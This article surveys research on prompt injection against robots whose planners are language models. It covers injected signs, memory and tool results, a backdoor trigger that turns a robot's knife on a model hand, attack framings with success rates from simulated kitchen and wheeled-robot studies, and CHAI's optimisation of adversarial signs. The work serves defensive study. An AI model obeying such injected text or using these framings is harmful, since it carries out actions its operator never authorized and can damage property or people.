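# Prompt injection against robots that use memory and external tools

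## How a robot that plans in language takes in instructions, memories and tool results

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places text in the model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of, or as well as, the user's. The term dates from 2022 and first described a weakness in text-processing applications. It now also applies to robots that use language models to plan.

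An embodied agent is an AI system whose outputs move a body, such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a drone, in a real or simulated world. In many recent designs, the planner is a large language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images. It turns a request and observations into a sequence of actions, which an executor made up of lower-level skills, motion planners and controllers carries out. Conventional robots took in structured goals, sensor streams and fixed programming interfaces, as Liu, Guo and colleagues note in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey from Wuhan University. A robot with a language-model planner may also take in free-form requests, text visible in the scene, retrieved documents, records of past tasks and messages from other robots. An attacker who can write into any of these may be able to change what the robot does without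 access to its motor controllers.

### One pass through the control loop

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a paper on authorization for robots, gives the example of a hospital delivery robot. An operator asks the robot to carry a package of medicine from the pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The operator's permission covers the public corridor, this package and the obstacle sensors, but not private offices, video recording, a substitute package or any other station.

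Liu and colleagues write the cycle that such a robot runs through as

(u, m_t, o_t) → s_t → h_t → p_t → a_t → r_{t+1} → x_{t+1}

where the subscript t counts time steps.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| u | The user's task | The request to bring the package to Station 101 |
| m_t | History, long-term memory and retrieved information | Notes from earlier deliveries, a ward schedule |
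| o_t | Raw observation | Camera images, distance readings, sound |
| s_t | Structured state of the world | Package in gripper, robot in corridor, door closed |
| h_t | Internal reasoning | The model's working, in words or in hidden activations |
| p_t | High-level plan | Drive to Station 101, then put the package on the counter |
| a_t | Executable action | A call to the navigation function with "Station 101" as its target |
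| r_{t+1} | State of the robot after the action | New position, gripper still closed |
| x_{t+1} | State of the physical environment | Where the package now is |

The agent then receives the next observation, o_{t+1}, from the changed environment, along with feedback about its action. If the agent has long-term memory, which keeps records after a session ends, part of what happened also reappears in m_t weeks later.

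The planner uses the request, the memory and the observation together to estimate the state of the world and then to form its plan. Only the request, u, carries the operator's authority, but the formula does not rank it above the other two.

### What a robot tool looks like

The formula doesn't specify how a request becomes a motion in practice. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how one system, Thea, does this. Thea is a harness, which is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to a body. They ran it on three different robots. Its design comes from coding agents, which write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

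At each turn, the harness gathers everything the model will read. The model answers with one tool call, and the harness executes it and appends the result to the record. The cycle repeats until the model answers without a tool call, which ends the task. The model is limited to one call per turn because the consequences of a physical action are hard to predict.

In one logged run, a user asked for a bottle of water. The robot drove to the pantry, where the camera showed several drinks but no plain water. The model called a tool that asks the user a question, and the user chose orange juice. The robot made three short moves to get within reach of the bottle. The model then called the grasping tool, and a separate check confirmed the grasp. The robot drove to the desk, made four small corrections to its position and put the bottle down, completing the job in 13 turns.

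A tool is a function the planner can call by name. In Thea, everything the planner can do is a tool, including driving, grasping and asking a question. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of the arguments it accepts, written in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets models discover tools, get their descriptions and call them. Before a call, this definition is the only information the model has about the tool.

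A physical tool needs a fuller description than a software tool because it can fail in ways that depend on the scene. The description of Thea's grasping tool, pick_up, covers when to use it, when not to use it, what it returns and what must already be true, typically that the target is within reach and the gripper is empty. The same file holds a post-condition, a few sentences on how the scene should look if the call succeeded. The planner never receives the post-condition. It goes to a separate vision-language model, the evaluator, which also receives the current camera images and judges whether the grasp worked. Wang and colleagues separate the planner from the evaluator because a model is an unreliable judge of its own work.

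Every tool call returns either a success flag with a value or a failure flag with a reason in plain words. After one failed grasp, the evaluator recorded that the bottle was still on the table and that the gripper had closed without lifting it. It gave the reason that the robot had stopped too far away. The planner's next call depends on that explanation, and might move the robot closer or switch to a tool that uses a different controller.

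A calculation in the same paper gives an idea of how much depends on these verdicts. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds, α the chance that the evaluator judges an attempt correctly, and k the number of attempts allowed. The evaluator triggers a retry with probability

r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

and the step truly succeeds within k attempts with probability

q = pα(1 − r^k) / (1 − r).

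If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.8, five unchecked steps in a row all succeed with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. With an evaluator of accuracy α = 0.93 and k = 5, r is 0.242, each step's probability of success rises to q ≈ 0.98, and the five-step task succeeds with probability 0.91. The value of α comes from a test on 90 moments in recorded runs, where the evaluator averaged 93.3% accuracy. All its errors were false reports of success. If α drops to 0.5, q falls below p, so an evaluator no better than chance leaves the robot worse off than having no evaluator.

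The formula treats wrong verdicts as chance errors, so it does not cover an attacker who can write the verdict. Still, a designer can't simply withhold tool results from the planner, because on these numbers a robot without them would fail at most long tasks.

### Planners with separate skills, and models without a readable plan

Thea's planner works above a set of skills. The other main design, a vision-language-action model (VLA), is a single model that maps images and an instruction directly to robot motions. The loop's s_t, h_t and p_t may still exist inside a VLA, but as Liu and colleagues point out, the model may not expose them, in which case nobody can read the plan before the arm moves.

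One robot often combines both designs. Thea's pick_up may run a generated program, a small imitation-learning policy or a VLA named π0.5, and the planner cannot distinguish between them. A VLA outputs motions continuously and does not signal when it has finished, so the evaluator checks it at intervals and decides whether to let it continue. Wang and colleagues also ran π0.5 on its own. The gap between the methods was small on a single pick-and-place task but widened as tasks grew longer, because a policy running alone did not detect failures partway through and so did not recover from them.

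A separate planner has a security advantage because it produces a written plan or a named function call before the robot moves, and a designer can add a check at that point. But if the executor carries out whatever the planner sends without checking it, every upstream deception reaches the executor too. A VLA has no such point for a check, though when it serves only as a tool it may receive a narrower input, such as the phrase "orange juice" instead of the whole conversation. It still receives the camera image unfiltered.

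### Why a language model does not separate data from instructions

Conventional software faces a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the supplied value as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models offer no equivalent. He writes that a language model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). In his example, a job candidate hides a sentence in a CV asking for approval, and the model that scores the CV may act on it. He suspects that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and he advises designers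 to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that a less privileged party may always be able to steer.

Developers try to separate instructions from information with role tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how a model receives system rules, user messages, retrieved content and its own earlier reasoning as a single stream of tokens, which the tags divide into parts. The model should treat text under a user tag as a request to answer and text under a tool tag as information, never as a command. To test whether models do this, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell trained classifiers on a model's internal states, using identical text under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When they applied the classifiers to text whose style and tag disagreed, the internal state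 matched the role suggested by the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines this separation and proposes a test for it. The tester places an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or among the data and compares the outputs. A model that separates the two well follows the instruction only when it appears among the instructions. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the models in that study did this reliably, and attributes part of the problem to the network's first layer. That layer turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A given token gets the same embedding whether it belongs to a command or a document, so the model has to infer its role from context.

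Zverev and colleagues rotated the embeddings of data tokens through a fixed angle to help the model distinguish data from instructions. On one benchmark of indirect injection, the average attack success rate, the share of attacks that made the model's output violate its instruction, fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another, it fell only from 45% to 36%. The lack of a boundary between instructions and data is therefore partly a design choice, and David C's pessimism may prove too strong, but rotation alone does not reliably prevent injection.

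The method also assumes that the designer can label each input as data or instruction beforehand. This is easy for an email client, where the contents of an email are data, but harder for a robot. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives the example of a "Do Not Enter" sign, which reaches the robot through the camera like the rest of the scene but should override the user's instruction. A robot that ignored all the text it saw would also be dangerous. The paper calls the resulting difficulty trust boundary confusion.

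### Injection, jailbreak and backdoor

In direct prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives through the channel meant for the user's instructions, such as a spoken command or a message typed into the operator's app. In indirect prompt injection, it arrives through material the robot reads while working, such as a sign, a web page, a memory or a tool result. An indirect attack requires no access to the robot's controls, and the user may have done nothing wrong.

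In a jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break the rules its developer gave it. The two categories sometimes overlap. Ye and colleagues, for example, count a jailbreak as injection when the user's message imitates a system prompt. For a jailbreak to succeed against a robot, the model must agree to the request, the planner must produce a plan that serves the malicious goal, and the executor must be able to carry it out. Liu and colleagues warn that studies overestimate the physical risk when they count every failure to refuse as a successful attack.

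A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model during training and activates later with a trigger. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted one while fine-tuning a robot's planner. In the demonstration that Popular Science describes, a trigger word at the end of a request to cut an apple made the robot turn its plastic knife on a model hand. The request contained no dangerous instruction, so anyone who inspected it would have found only an odd word.

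Attacks on the sensors are a separate problem. They make the robot observe something incorrectly, as when a patterned sticker on a wall causes the vision system to mistake a chair for a door. When a false sign misleads the robot, the model has read the words correctly but given them too much authority.

### The notice about Station 103

In an example from Chepuri and Srivastava, a delivery robot on its way to Station 101 passes a printed notice that the station has closed and all packages now go to Station 103. They leave open whether the notice is genuine, malicious or out of date. The robot's model treats the notice as a change of mission and plans a new route. The new route involves no collision, excess speed or dangerous handling, so an ordinary safety monitor may well approve every action.

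The operator, however, permitted a delivery to Station 101, and nobody with authority has changed that. An action is authorized if the user permitted it, whether or not it is physically safe. In the paper's notation, S(s, a) = 1 means that action a is safe in state s, and Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that mission M authorizes in state s at time t. The delivery to Station 103 is safe, so it satisfies S, but it is not authorized, so it is outside Π_M. A well-built robot might stop, ask the operator, or wait for a cryptographically signed change of mission.

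Sorting signs by whether they lead to safe behaviour doesn't help much here. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* counts a visual instruction as helpful if following it leads to a plan that satisfies the safety constraints. Read literally, that test would count the notice as helpful, since both stations are equally safe places to put down a package.

Thea's checks would probably let it through as well. Its motion filter measures the distance to obstacles. Its evaluator compares the camera images with the post-condition of a single tool and never receives the user's request, so a package resting on the counter of Station 103 would pass as a successful placement. The model's standing instructions contain seven rules. One requires it to update the plan from the latest evidence after each tool result. Another prohibits it from inventing the user's intent and requires it to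 ask when the evidence is insufficient, which might help if the model recognised that it was. None of the rules limits how text in a camera image may change the plan. Wang and colleagues built the system to finish chores and their experiments involve no attacker, so this assessment is an inference from the design.

The same false message could reach the planner through memory or a tool instead of a sign. An attacker with access to the robot's stored records could add a note that packages for Station 101 go to Station 103. A tool that looks up the ward schedule could return the false closure. A navigation tool could also give the closure as the reason for a failed call, which is risky because the planner uses that reply to decide what to do next. Liu and colleagues put memory and tool replies in one category, auxiliary context, and signs in another. Grouping them by how long the message lasts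 gives different categories, and Thea's design is specific enough to trace each route.

The sign stays in the model's input for the shortest time, because Thea replaces the camera images before every decision. Once the robot has turned the corner, the sign is no longer in the input. It may still affect later decisions, because the model's own messages stay in the record, including whatever it wrote about Station 103 and the call that sent the robot there.

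The tool reply lasts longer because tool results accumulate through a session, a continuous period of work in which one task follows another, and are cleared when it ends. If the operator sends the robot out again that afternoon, the false closure is still in the input when the new task begins. It may have been shortened, because the harness summarises older messages when space runs low.

Memory lasts longer than instructions or tool results. Thea keeps preferences, conventions and general lessons in a file that it loads at the start of every task, and the contents stay in the model's context at every turn. The paper describes a step that adds entries to this file but none that removes them. A false note about Station 101 would therefore still misdirect deliveries a month after an attacker planted it.

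A message can also move from temporary notes into lasting memory. When a task ends, a model call reviews its notes, picks out what seems worth keeping and gives each item a confidence score. The harness stores the items that score above a threshold. A general lesson goes into the memory file. A lesson about one tool goes into that tool's file, and a summary of it then appears in the tool's description, which the model must follow under the standing rules. "Packages for Station 101 now go to Station 103" looks much like a useful workplace convention, and the notes would show a smooth delivery. It is unknown whether the threshold would stop it. Liu and colleagues expect this kind of problem in general, because a one-off injection often ends when its text disappears, whereas a poisoned memory can return repeatedly as experience, and automatic summaries may entrench it further.

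## Injected instructions in simulated robots

In a simulator, researchers can give a robot the same chore many times, with and without an attacker's text, and count what changes. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) reports 252 such runs in a simulated kitchen. A second experiment, from June 2026, used five language models in turn to control a small wheeled robot. The kitchen experiment gives more detail about how injected text moves through a planner, but the wheeled-robot experiment has much larger samples.

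### The kitchen and its planner

The kitchen robots ran on LLaMAR, a planning system for teams of robots that splits its work among four language-model modules. As Morrison Orozco, Navak and colleagues explain in *LLaMAR* (2024), the Planner breaks the user's task into subtasks, and the Actor picks each robot's next action. After the simulator carries out the actions, the Corrector works out why any of them failed, the Verifier decides which subtasks are complete, and the cycle repeats. Every module reads the task, the robots' observations, the subtask lists and a shared memory in one input, where only labels separate what the user asked for from what a robot has seen.

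Nagaraja and colleagues ran this system in one kitchen of the AI2-THOR household simulator. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, because the model LLaMAR was built around is no longer available. The public code they used also omits the Corrector, which probably made their robots less capable. In Morrison Orozco and colleagues' tests, two robots completed 66% of tasks with all four modules and 45% without the Corrector. With no attacker, a single robot in Nagaraja and colleagues' study put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge within 30 steps in 7 of 10 runs.

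The researchers added the attacker's text in one of two places. In the direct version, they appended it to the task field, as if someone had tampered with the robot's job queue. In the indirect version, they appended it to the list of things the robot could see, as if it came from a notice on the counter. LLaMAR can't read text in images, so the researchers put no notice in the simulated kitchen and added the words directly to the list. Nagaraja and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound because real character recognition would garble some signs. A real sign would also have to be in the robot's view. The attacker knew the names of the robots and objects but had never seen the prompts, and there was no filter to block the injected text.

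The study used two hostile goals. The short one was to break a mug and an egg. The long one was to pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door, in that order. AI2-THOR doesn't simulate fire or injury, and the long goal ends before the microwave is switched on, so the danger in both cases is inferred from the robot's actions. The study's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of a goal's steps that the simulator confirmed, averaged over runs. A robot that broke the mug but not the egg scored 0.5.

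### Five framings

Nagaraja and colleagues worded the attack in five ways. The first was a bare instruction. The second was presented as having the authority of a supervisor or system. The third was a false safety notice that gave a plausible reason for the hostile action. The fourth was a false report that the fridge had broken down, and its goal differed from the others because it sent the food to the bin. The fifth imitated the format in which software issues commands to a robot. Each figure in the table is an average ASR over five runs with a single robot.

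| Framing | Short goal, observations | Short goal, task field | Long goal, observations | Long goal, task field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 0.20 | 0.50 | not tested | not tested |
| False authority | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| False safety notice | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| False fault report (own goal) | 0.20 | 0.00 | not tested | not tested |
| Command format | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

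The model treated observations somewhat differently from instructions, but only when the attacker used a bare instruction, which worked less than half as well among the observations as in the task field. When the attacker added a claim of authority, a safety reason or a command format, the gap on the short goal shrank to 0.10 or less, and where a gap remained, the attack worked slightly better among the observations.

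The safety notice was more effective than the false-authority message, which was worded more forcefully. Under false authority, the robot abandoned the groceries almost immediately and put nothing in the fridge in any of the ten short-goal runs, but it typically broke only one of the two target objects. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to how little of the kitchen the robot had explored. A LLaMAR robot can navigate only to objects it has already found, and this one turned to the attacker's goal before looking around. With the safety notice, the robot kept working on the groceries for longer, so it saw more of the kitchen and broke more of the target objects. It then went back to the groceries.

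The false fault report is the closest of the five to the notice about Station 103, because it gives a false reason to take the goods somewhere else. It mostly stalled the robot rather than diverting it. In ten runs, no food reached the fridge, and the robot carried out the attacker's alternative in only one. Stalling the robot is enough for an attacker who just wants the work to stop. Chepuri and Srivastava's list of known threats to robots includes plausible false warnings that keep a robot stopped or distracted.

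### How the 80 single-robot runs ended

Nagaraja and colleagues sorted the 80 runs into four outcomes, according to whether the attacker's goal and the user's task succeeded.

| Outcome | Short goal and fault report (50 runs) | Long goal (30 runs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack: attack succeeded, task failed | 27 | 17 | 44 |
| Both completed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Injection resisted: attack failed, task succeeded | 4 | 2 | 6 |
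| Denial of service: both failed | 11 | 9 | 20 |

The label "full hijack" overstates some of the results, because the category must include runs in which the robot broke only one of the two objects. In the first column, 35 of 50 runs count as full hijacks. If the robot had carried out the whole hostile goal in all 35, the average ASR would be at least 0.70, but it is 0.45. If one completed step is enough to count, the averages imply that the robot finished the whole goal in about ten of the 50 runs.

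The denial-of-service figure can include failures that the attack did not cause, because the robot missed its target in 3 of 10 runs with no attacker. A run in which the model ignored the injected text and then dropped the lettuce would count as denial of service, not as resistance. The failures under the false fault report can safely be attributed to the attack, since the robot delivered none of its items in ten runs, compared with 77% normally. The cause is much less certain for the long goal injected through observations. With the command format, for example, the robot delivered 67% of its items and took almost no hostile steps, so its failures look like those that occur without an attacker.

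The attack would be hardest for an operator to notice in the ten runs where both goals succeeded. The robot put the bread, lettuce and tomato in the fridge, so a check on whether it did its job would pass. The operator would notice that it had also broken things only by comparing its actions with what the user had permitted.

### Why four steps were harder than two

Nagaraja and colleagues tried three framings with both goals. Through observations, the average ASR was 0.63 for the short goal and 0.15 for the long one, which means that on average less than one of the long goal's four steps was completed per run. Through the task field, the average fell only from 0.57 to 0.45, and the command format worked equally well with both goals.

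The paper's explanation is that all the modules read the task field, so the Planner turns the attacker's goal into subtasks, the Actor carries them out and the Verifier tracks progress. Under this explanation, text placed among the observations reaches only the Actor, and the Planner keeps producing legitimate subtasks that steer the robot back to its original task.

The first half of this is plausible, but the second half conflicts with evidence that the Planner did see the injected text. In the prompts that Morrison Orozco and colleagues published, the Planner also receives every robot's observations. Later in their own paper, Nagaraja and colleagues found that the Planner wrote hostile subtasks after reading injected observations.

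Perhaps the difference arises because hostile steps in the task field look like part of the job each time a module reads it, while hostile steps in the observations conflict at every decision with a task field that mentions only groceries. A two-step goal can succeed if the robot follows the injected text a couple of times, but the knife and the microwave require it to do so several times in the right order. Nobody ran a version in which the Planner really couldn't see the observations, which would help decide between the two explanations.

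If attacks that require more actions are harder to carry out, that offers only limited protection, because many harmful behaviors, such as driving to the wrong station, take only one or two actions.

### Broken mugs and an egg that could still be sliced

The researchers then tested false authority and the false safety notice (one of the highest scorers) on two other chores, again with one robot. The first chore was to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge, and the second was to slice bread, lettuce, a tomato and an egg. Of 40 runs, 34 ended in full hijack, 5 with both goals completed and 1 in denial of service.

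The mug was now both a target for the attacker and part of the user's task. The robot broke it in 19 of 20 runs, each time before trying to put it away. In all five runs where the safety notice came through the observations, the robot resumed the task and stored the plate and the bowl, but the mug was already broken, so exactly two thirds of the task was done. A software agent can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but a robot usually can't undo physical damage, so a defence fails if it detects the attack even one step late.

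A simulator can distort this sort of measurement. AI2-THOR, for example, lets a robot slice an egg it has already smashed. With the safety notice among its observations, the robot completed the slicing task in 4 of 5 runs, compared with 2 of 10 without an attack, apparently because the notice led it to the egg sooner. All five runs counted as "both completed" in this part of the study were slicing runs of this kind, and they would have been hijacks in a real kitchen, where a smashed egg can't be sliced.

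The slicing task also raised the success rate of the false-authority framing from 0.50 to 0.90, even though the injected text was the same. Slicing four items takes the robot around more of the kitchen, including past the egg. A single attack success rate for a model or a framing is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which task the robot was doing.

### From one robot's observations to another robot's hands

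LLaMAR was designed for teams of robots, and its Actor normally chooses actions for all of them in a single model call. Nagaraja and colleagues used the false safety notice to test whether text seen by one robot could change what another did. The robots are called Alice and Bob, and Alice always comes first in the prompt.

When only Alice's observations contained the notice, Bob took part in the breakage in all five runs. When only Bob's observations contained it, Alice never took part. With three robots, a notice in Alice's observations led Bob and Charlie, the third robot, to act in three of five runs each. A notice in Charlie's observations affected neither of the others.

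With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 5 extends down to 48%, and the interval for 0 out of 5 extends up to 52%. When the researchers later repeated the Alice-only condition, Bob acted in three of five runs. The direction of the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 100% figure is not a precise estimate.

In the published prompt, the Actor receives every robot's observations before it writes its reasoning, a note for the memory and finally an action for each robot. The model has therefore read the notice before it writes anything, whichever robot the notice belongs to. This contradicts the explanation given by Nagaraja and colleagues, who attribute the direction to the order of the prompt. They say the model has Alice's notice in its context when it writes Bob's action, but has already written Alice's action by the time it reaches a notice belonging to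 Bob.

The average number of hostile actions per run suggests something else.

| Whose observations contained the notice | Hostile actions by Alice | Hostile actions by Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice only | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Bob only | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Both | 2.4 | 7.2 |

Bob did most of the breaking in every condition, regardless of which robot had seen the notice. The model seems to have kept Alice on the groceries and given the extra job to Bob. This looks more like a division of labour than an injection spreading from earlier robots to later ones. Bob comes second in the output, had less to do, and may have started nearer to the mug, and any of these could explain why he got the job. The study didn't swap the order of the two robots while keeping everything else the same, which would have been a simple test of whether order matters. The evidence for the paper's advice to put robots that handle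 untrusted input last in the prompt is therefore weak.

The runs do show that a shared call lets text from one robot's surroundings direct another robot's body. Sharing a call also makes it more common for both the chore and the attack to succeed, since one robot can do the chore while another does the damage. Both succeeded in 13 of 30 attacked team runs (43%), compared with 12.5% for single robots. In the Alice-only runs, Alice kept working on the groceries while Bob, whose observations were clean, broke things. An investigator who checked only Bob's inputs would find no attack. To trace it, the system would need to record where each piece of information came from (its provenance) and keep that record from Alice's observations through the model to Bob's action.

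### Separate calls and the memory they still shared

An obvious remedy is to give each robot its own call to the Actor, containing only that robot's observations and state. Nagaraja and colleagues tried this with the notice in Alice's observations. Bob acted on the notice in none of five runs, compared with three of five when the robots shared a call.

That comparison is weak on its own. If the change made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.17 by Fisher's exact test. Adding the five earlier shared-call runs from the same condition makes the comparison 8 of 10 against 0 of 5 and lowers the probability to about 0.007. Pooling runs after the fact is not ideal, but five more runs with three robots and separate calls also showed no spread, so the effect is probably real.

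Giving each robot its own call didn't protect Alice. She took over the breaking that the shared call had assigned to Bob, and her hostile actions rose from 0.8 to 4.4 per run. The team's attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 0.90 to 0.50. When both robots had the notice in their observations, Bob acted on it in every run, whether the calls were shared or separate.

The robots still shared a Planner, a Verifier, a list of subtasks and a memory. In three of the five runs with separate calls, the Planner read Alice's notice and wrote hostile subtasks that then appeared in Bob's input, but the Actor did not have Bob carry them out. Nagaraja and colleagues think the task field, which still mentioned only the groceries, took precedence over the subtasks.

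They then looked for wording that would get past this. Seven variants aimed at the Planner all changed its plan, and four replaced it completely, but Bob never acted on the result. Four more were designed to put the false hazard into the shared memory. One of these stayed there for up to 29 steps, and in one run Bob stopped and waited for confirmation that the egg was gone, which would be a success for an attacker who wanted to delay the work. The researchers tried each of the eleven variants only once, which is enough to show that an attack can work but not to rule one out.

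The twelfth variant presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food Bob was putting away, so it did not contradict his task. The false hazard entered the shared memory in all five runs. In four runs, the written reasons for Bob's actions began to mention it, even though he did his ordinary work correctly. In one run, he broke the egg 13 steps after all the groceries were in the fridge.

That timing suggests that a robot is easier to divert when it has no task pending. Nagaraja and colleagues propose ending the session as soon as the task is complete. In a robot that goes straight on to another job, this would help only if its memory were cleared too. LLaMAR's memory starts empty each time, so these runs couldn't show what effect the note about the egg would have had the following day.

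In the run where Bob broke the egg, he had mentioned the hazard in his stated reasons 20 steps earlier. The researchers suggest monitoring such reasoning for threats that don't appear in a robot's own observations, but they did not build or test a monitor. The idea has promise, though a robot in a team that shares information will often have good reason to mention something only another robot has seen.

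Giving every robot its own model removes the shared prompt, but the robots then have to send each other messages. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated such teams in a warehouse, a hospital and a cargo escort in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*. Their attacker jailbreaks one robot by talking to it, and the unsafe behaviour then spreads through the robots' messages. Of 832 unsafe events, 512 (61.5%) followed from forwarded messages rather than directly from the first robot. The attack procedure retries failed relays, so its rates don't apply to an instruction on a notice left on a kitchen counter. The simulations do show that using separate models offers little protection when the robots' messages are trusted.

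Huang and colleagues also tested a stronger model, GPT-5.1, in the warehouse. It scored 100 out of 100 for resisting malicious requests sent to it directly. But it scored 0.62 on their scale from 0 to 1 for how far unsafe behaviour reached the other robots, not far below the 0.69 of the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Results from GPT-4o-mini may not hold for newer models, but we can't assume that newer models have solved the problem.

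### Five models and a hundred repetitions

The wheeled-robot experiment compared models more systematically. It used a simulated TurtleBot3, a small research robot, running on ROS 2, the widely used software through which a robot's programs exchange messages on named channels called topics. The task was much simpler than the kitchen tasks. The user sent the robot to zone A, and the attacker injected text meant to send it to zone B. This task couldn't test long plans or show partial success, but its simplicity made 100 runs practical for each model and each type of text.

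The injected instructions were of three types. An explicit override was a command to the model to disregard its instructions. A false system line started on a new line and resembled a message from the system. False template marks were imitations of the role tags that some models use, placed around the command. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot went where the attacker wanted.

| Model | Approximate size (parameters) | Explicit override | False system line | False template marks |
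|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Size did not predict resistance. The 4-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models obeyed every injected command, and the only two models that ignored the explicit override were between them in size. The smaller Llama did better on that test than the larger one. Training may have taught the two resistant models to distrust the typical vocabulary of an override, but not to distrust text from the wrong source. That would explain why both gave in completely when the same command came in a different format, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. The results show that a bigger model isn't automatically safer, but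 five models from four families, served by two hosts, are not enough to separate the effect of size from that of training. DeepSeek's size is also ambiguous, because it uses only about 13 billion of its parameters at a time.

Most entries in the table are 0% or 100%, which suggests that a model given the same text gives nearly the same answer each time. Repeating one sentence a hundred times therefore measures how reliably that sentence works, but provides little evidence about other sentences an attacker might try.

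More runs did change the result for DeepSeek with the false template marks. The attack succeeded in all of the first five runs, but its success rate over 100 runs was 61%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 71%. At a true rate of 61%, five successes in a row would happen about one time in twelve. Nagaraja and colleagues repeated most of their attack conditions only five times, so some of their other figures are probably off by as much. The 61% rate is a little lower than the rate at which the model obeyed, because in 15% of the runs its answer arrived after an eight-second limit. Without those runs, the rate is about 72%.

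### Speech and range readings

The same experiment sent the attacks to DeepSeek as speech. A synthetic voice read them out, a speech-recognition program transcribed them, and the robot's planner received the transcript. Transcription ruined the template marks, with a word error rate of 92%. The attack still succeeded in 29 of 30 runs, and the one failure was a late reply. The typed version had a lower success rate, so the marks can't have been essential. The transcript still contained a garbled but recognisable request to go to zone B, and the model acted on it. Microphone noise may therefore be a poor defence. However, all 30 runs reused a single transcript of a clean recording, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of an echoing corridor or a real speaker.

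A character-recognition program read the attack text from four prepared pictures almost perfectly, including one the researchers had blurred. A filter then blocked all four, so there is no success rate for attacks through images. Clean pictures are also an easy case for character recognition, and a bandwidth problem cut short an attempt to use a real camera.

The last channel was the robot's laser range sensor. Its software turns the readings into a short description of which of eight directions are blocked and places it in the model's system prompt. The researchers published false readings on the sensor's topic. The robot turned left when the readings showed an obstacle ahead. It stopped when they showed all eight directions blocked, and also when they showed only the way ahead clear. Each result held in 30 out of 30 runs.

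The 100% success rate here shows the model reacting to false sensor readings that contain no instruction, whereas with zone B it obeyed an attacker. A robot should stop when its readings show it is surrounded. Any controller that trusted the same sensor could be fooled in much the same way, with or without a language model. Only the third case reveals something about the model, which treated being mostly boxed in as being trapped.

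The attack also requires access to the robot's internal network. ROS 2 doesn't authenticate messages by default, so a program that can publish false range readings can normally publish wheel commands too. An attacker could therefore drive the robot directly, without deceiving the planner. False readings would matter more on a robot whose designers had secured the wheel topic but not the sensor topic. ROS 2's optional security features can authenticate messages on both.

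## Signs and speech aimed at physical robots

Nagaraja and colleagues gave their kitchen robots the attacker's words as text, so no camera had to read them. Several groups have now tested printed signs with real cameras. The most developed attack is *CHAI* (Command Hijacking against embodied AI), from Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University.

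### How CHAI designs a sign

In CHAI, the attacker can place a sign where the robot will see it but can't touch the robot or its software. The attacker knows the robot's task and the developer's standing instructions to the model, and can query the same model in advance. Preparation matters because improvised signs often fail. In one street scene with pedestrians on the crossing, the model driving a car ignored a one-word sign but followed the same word in different colours.

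CHAI therefore searches over wording and appearance together. It looks for the sign π that maximises

Σ_i 1[ f(p, g(I_i; π)) = y_i ]

where I_i is one of several images of the scene, g pastes the sign into the image, p is the model's fixed text prompt, f is the model's decision and y_i is the decision the attacker wants. The bracket counts 1 when the two decisions match and 0 otherwise. The attacker doesn't know exactly where the robot's camera will be, so the sum rewards signs that work from many viewpoints.

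There are too many possible signs to try them all, so CHAI first has another language model propose short phrases. It pastes each phrase into the images in plain, high-contrast colours, counts how often the target model makes the decision the attacker wants, and returns that score to guide the next proposal. This produces a shortlist of ten phrases. CHAI then uses the cross-entropy method, which samples combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the best ones and shifts later sampling towards them. The method could also vary size, font and position, but the experiments varied only phrase and colours to save queries.

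### Landing, driving and tracking

Burbano and colleagues tested three tasks on images before they used a robot. In the landing task, a drone in an emergency chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof. In the driving task, a system called DriveLM looks at images from six cameras on a car and picks an action such as braking, and the attacker tries to make it pick a different one. In the tracking task, a drone system called CloudTrack searches for a police car, and the attacker marks an ordinary car so that the drone follows it instead.

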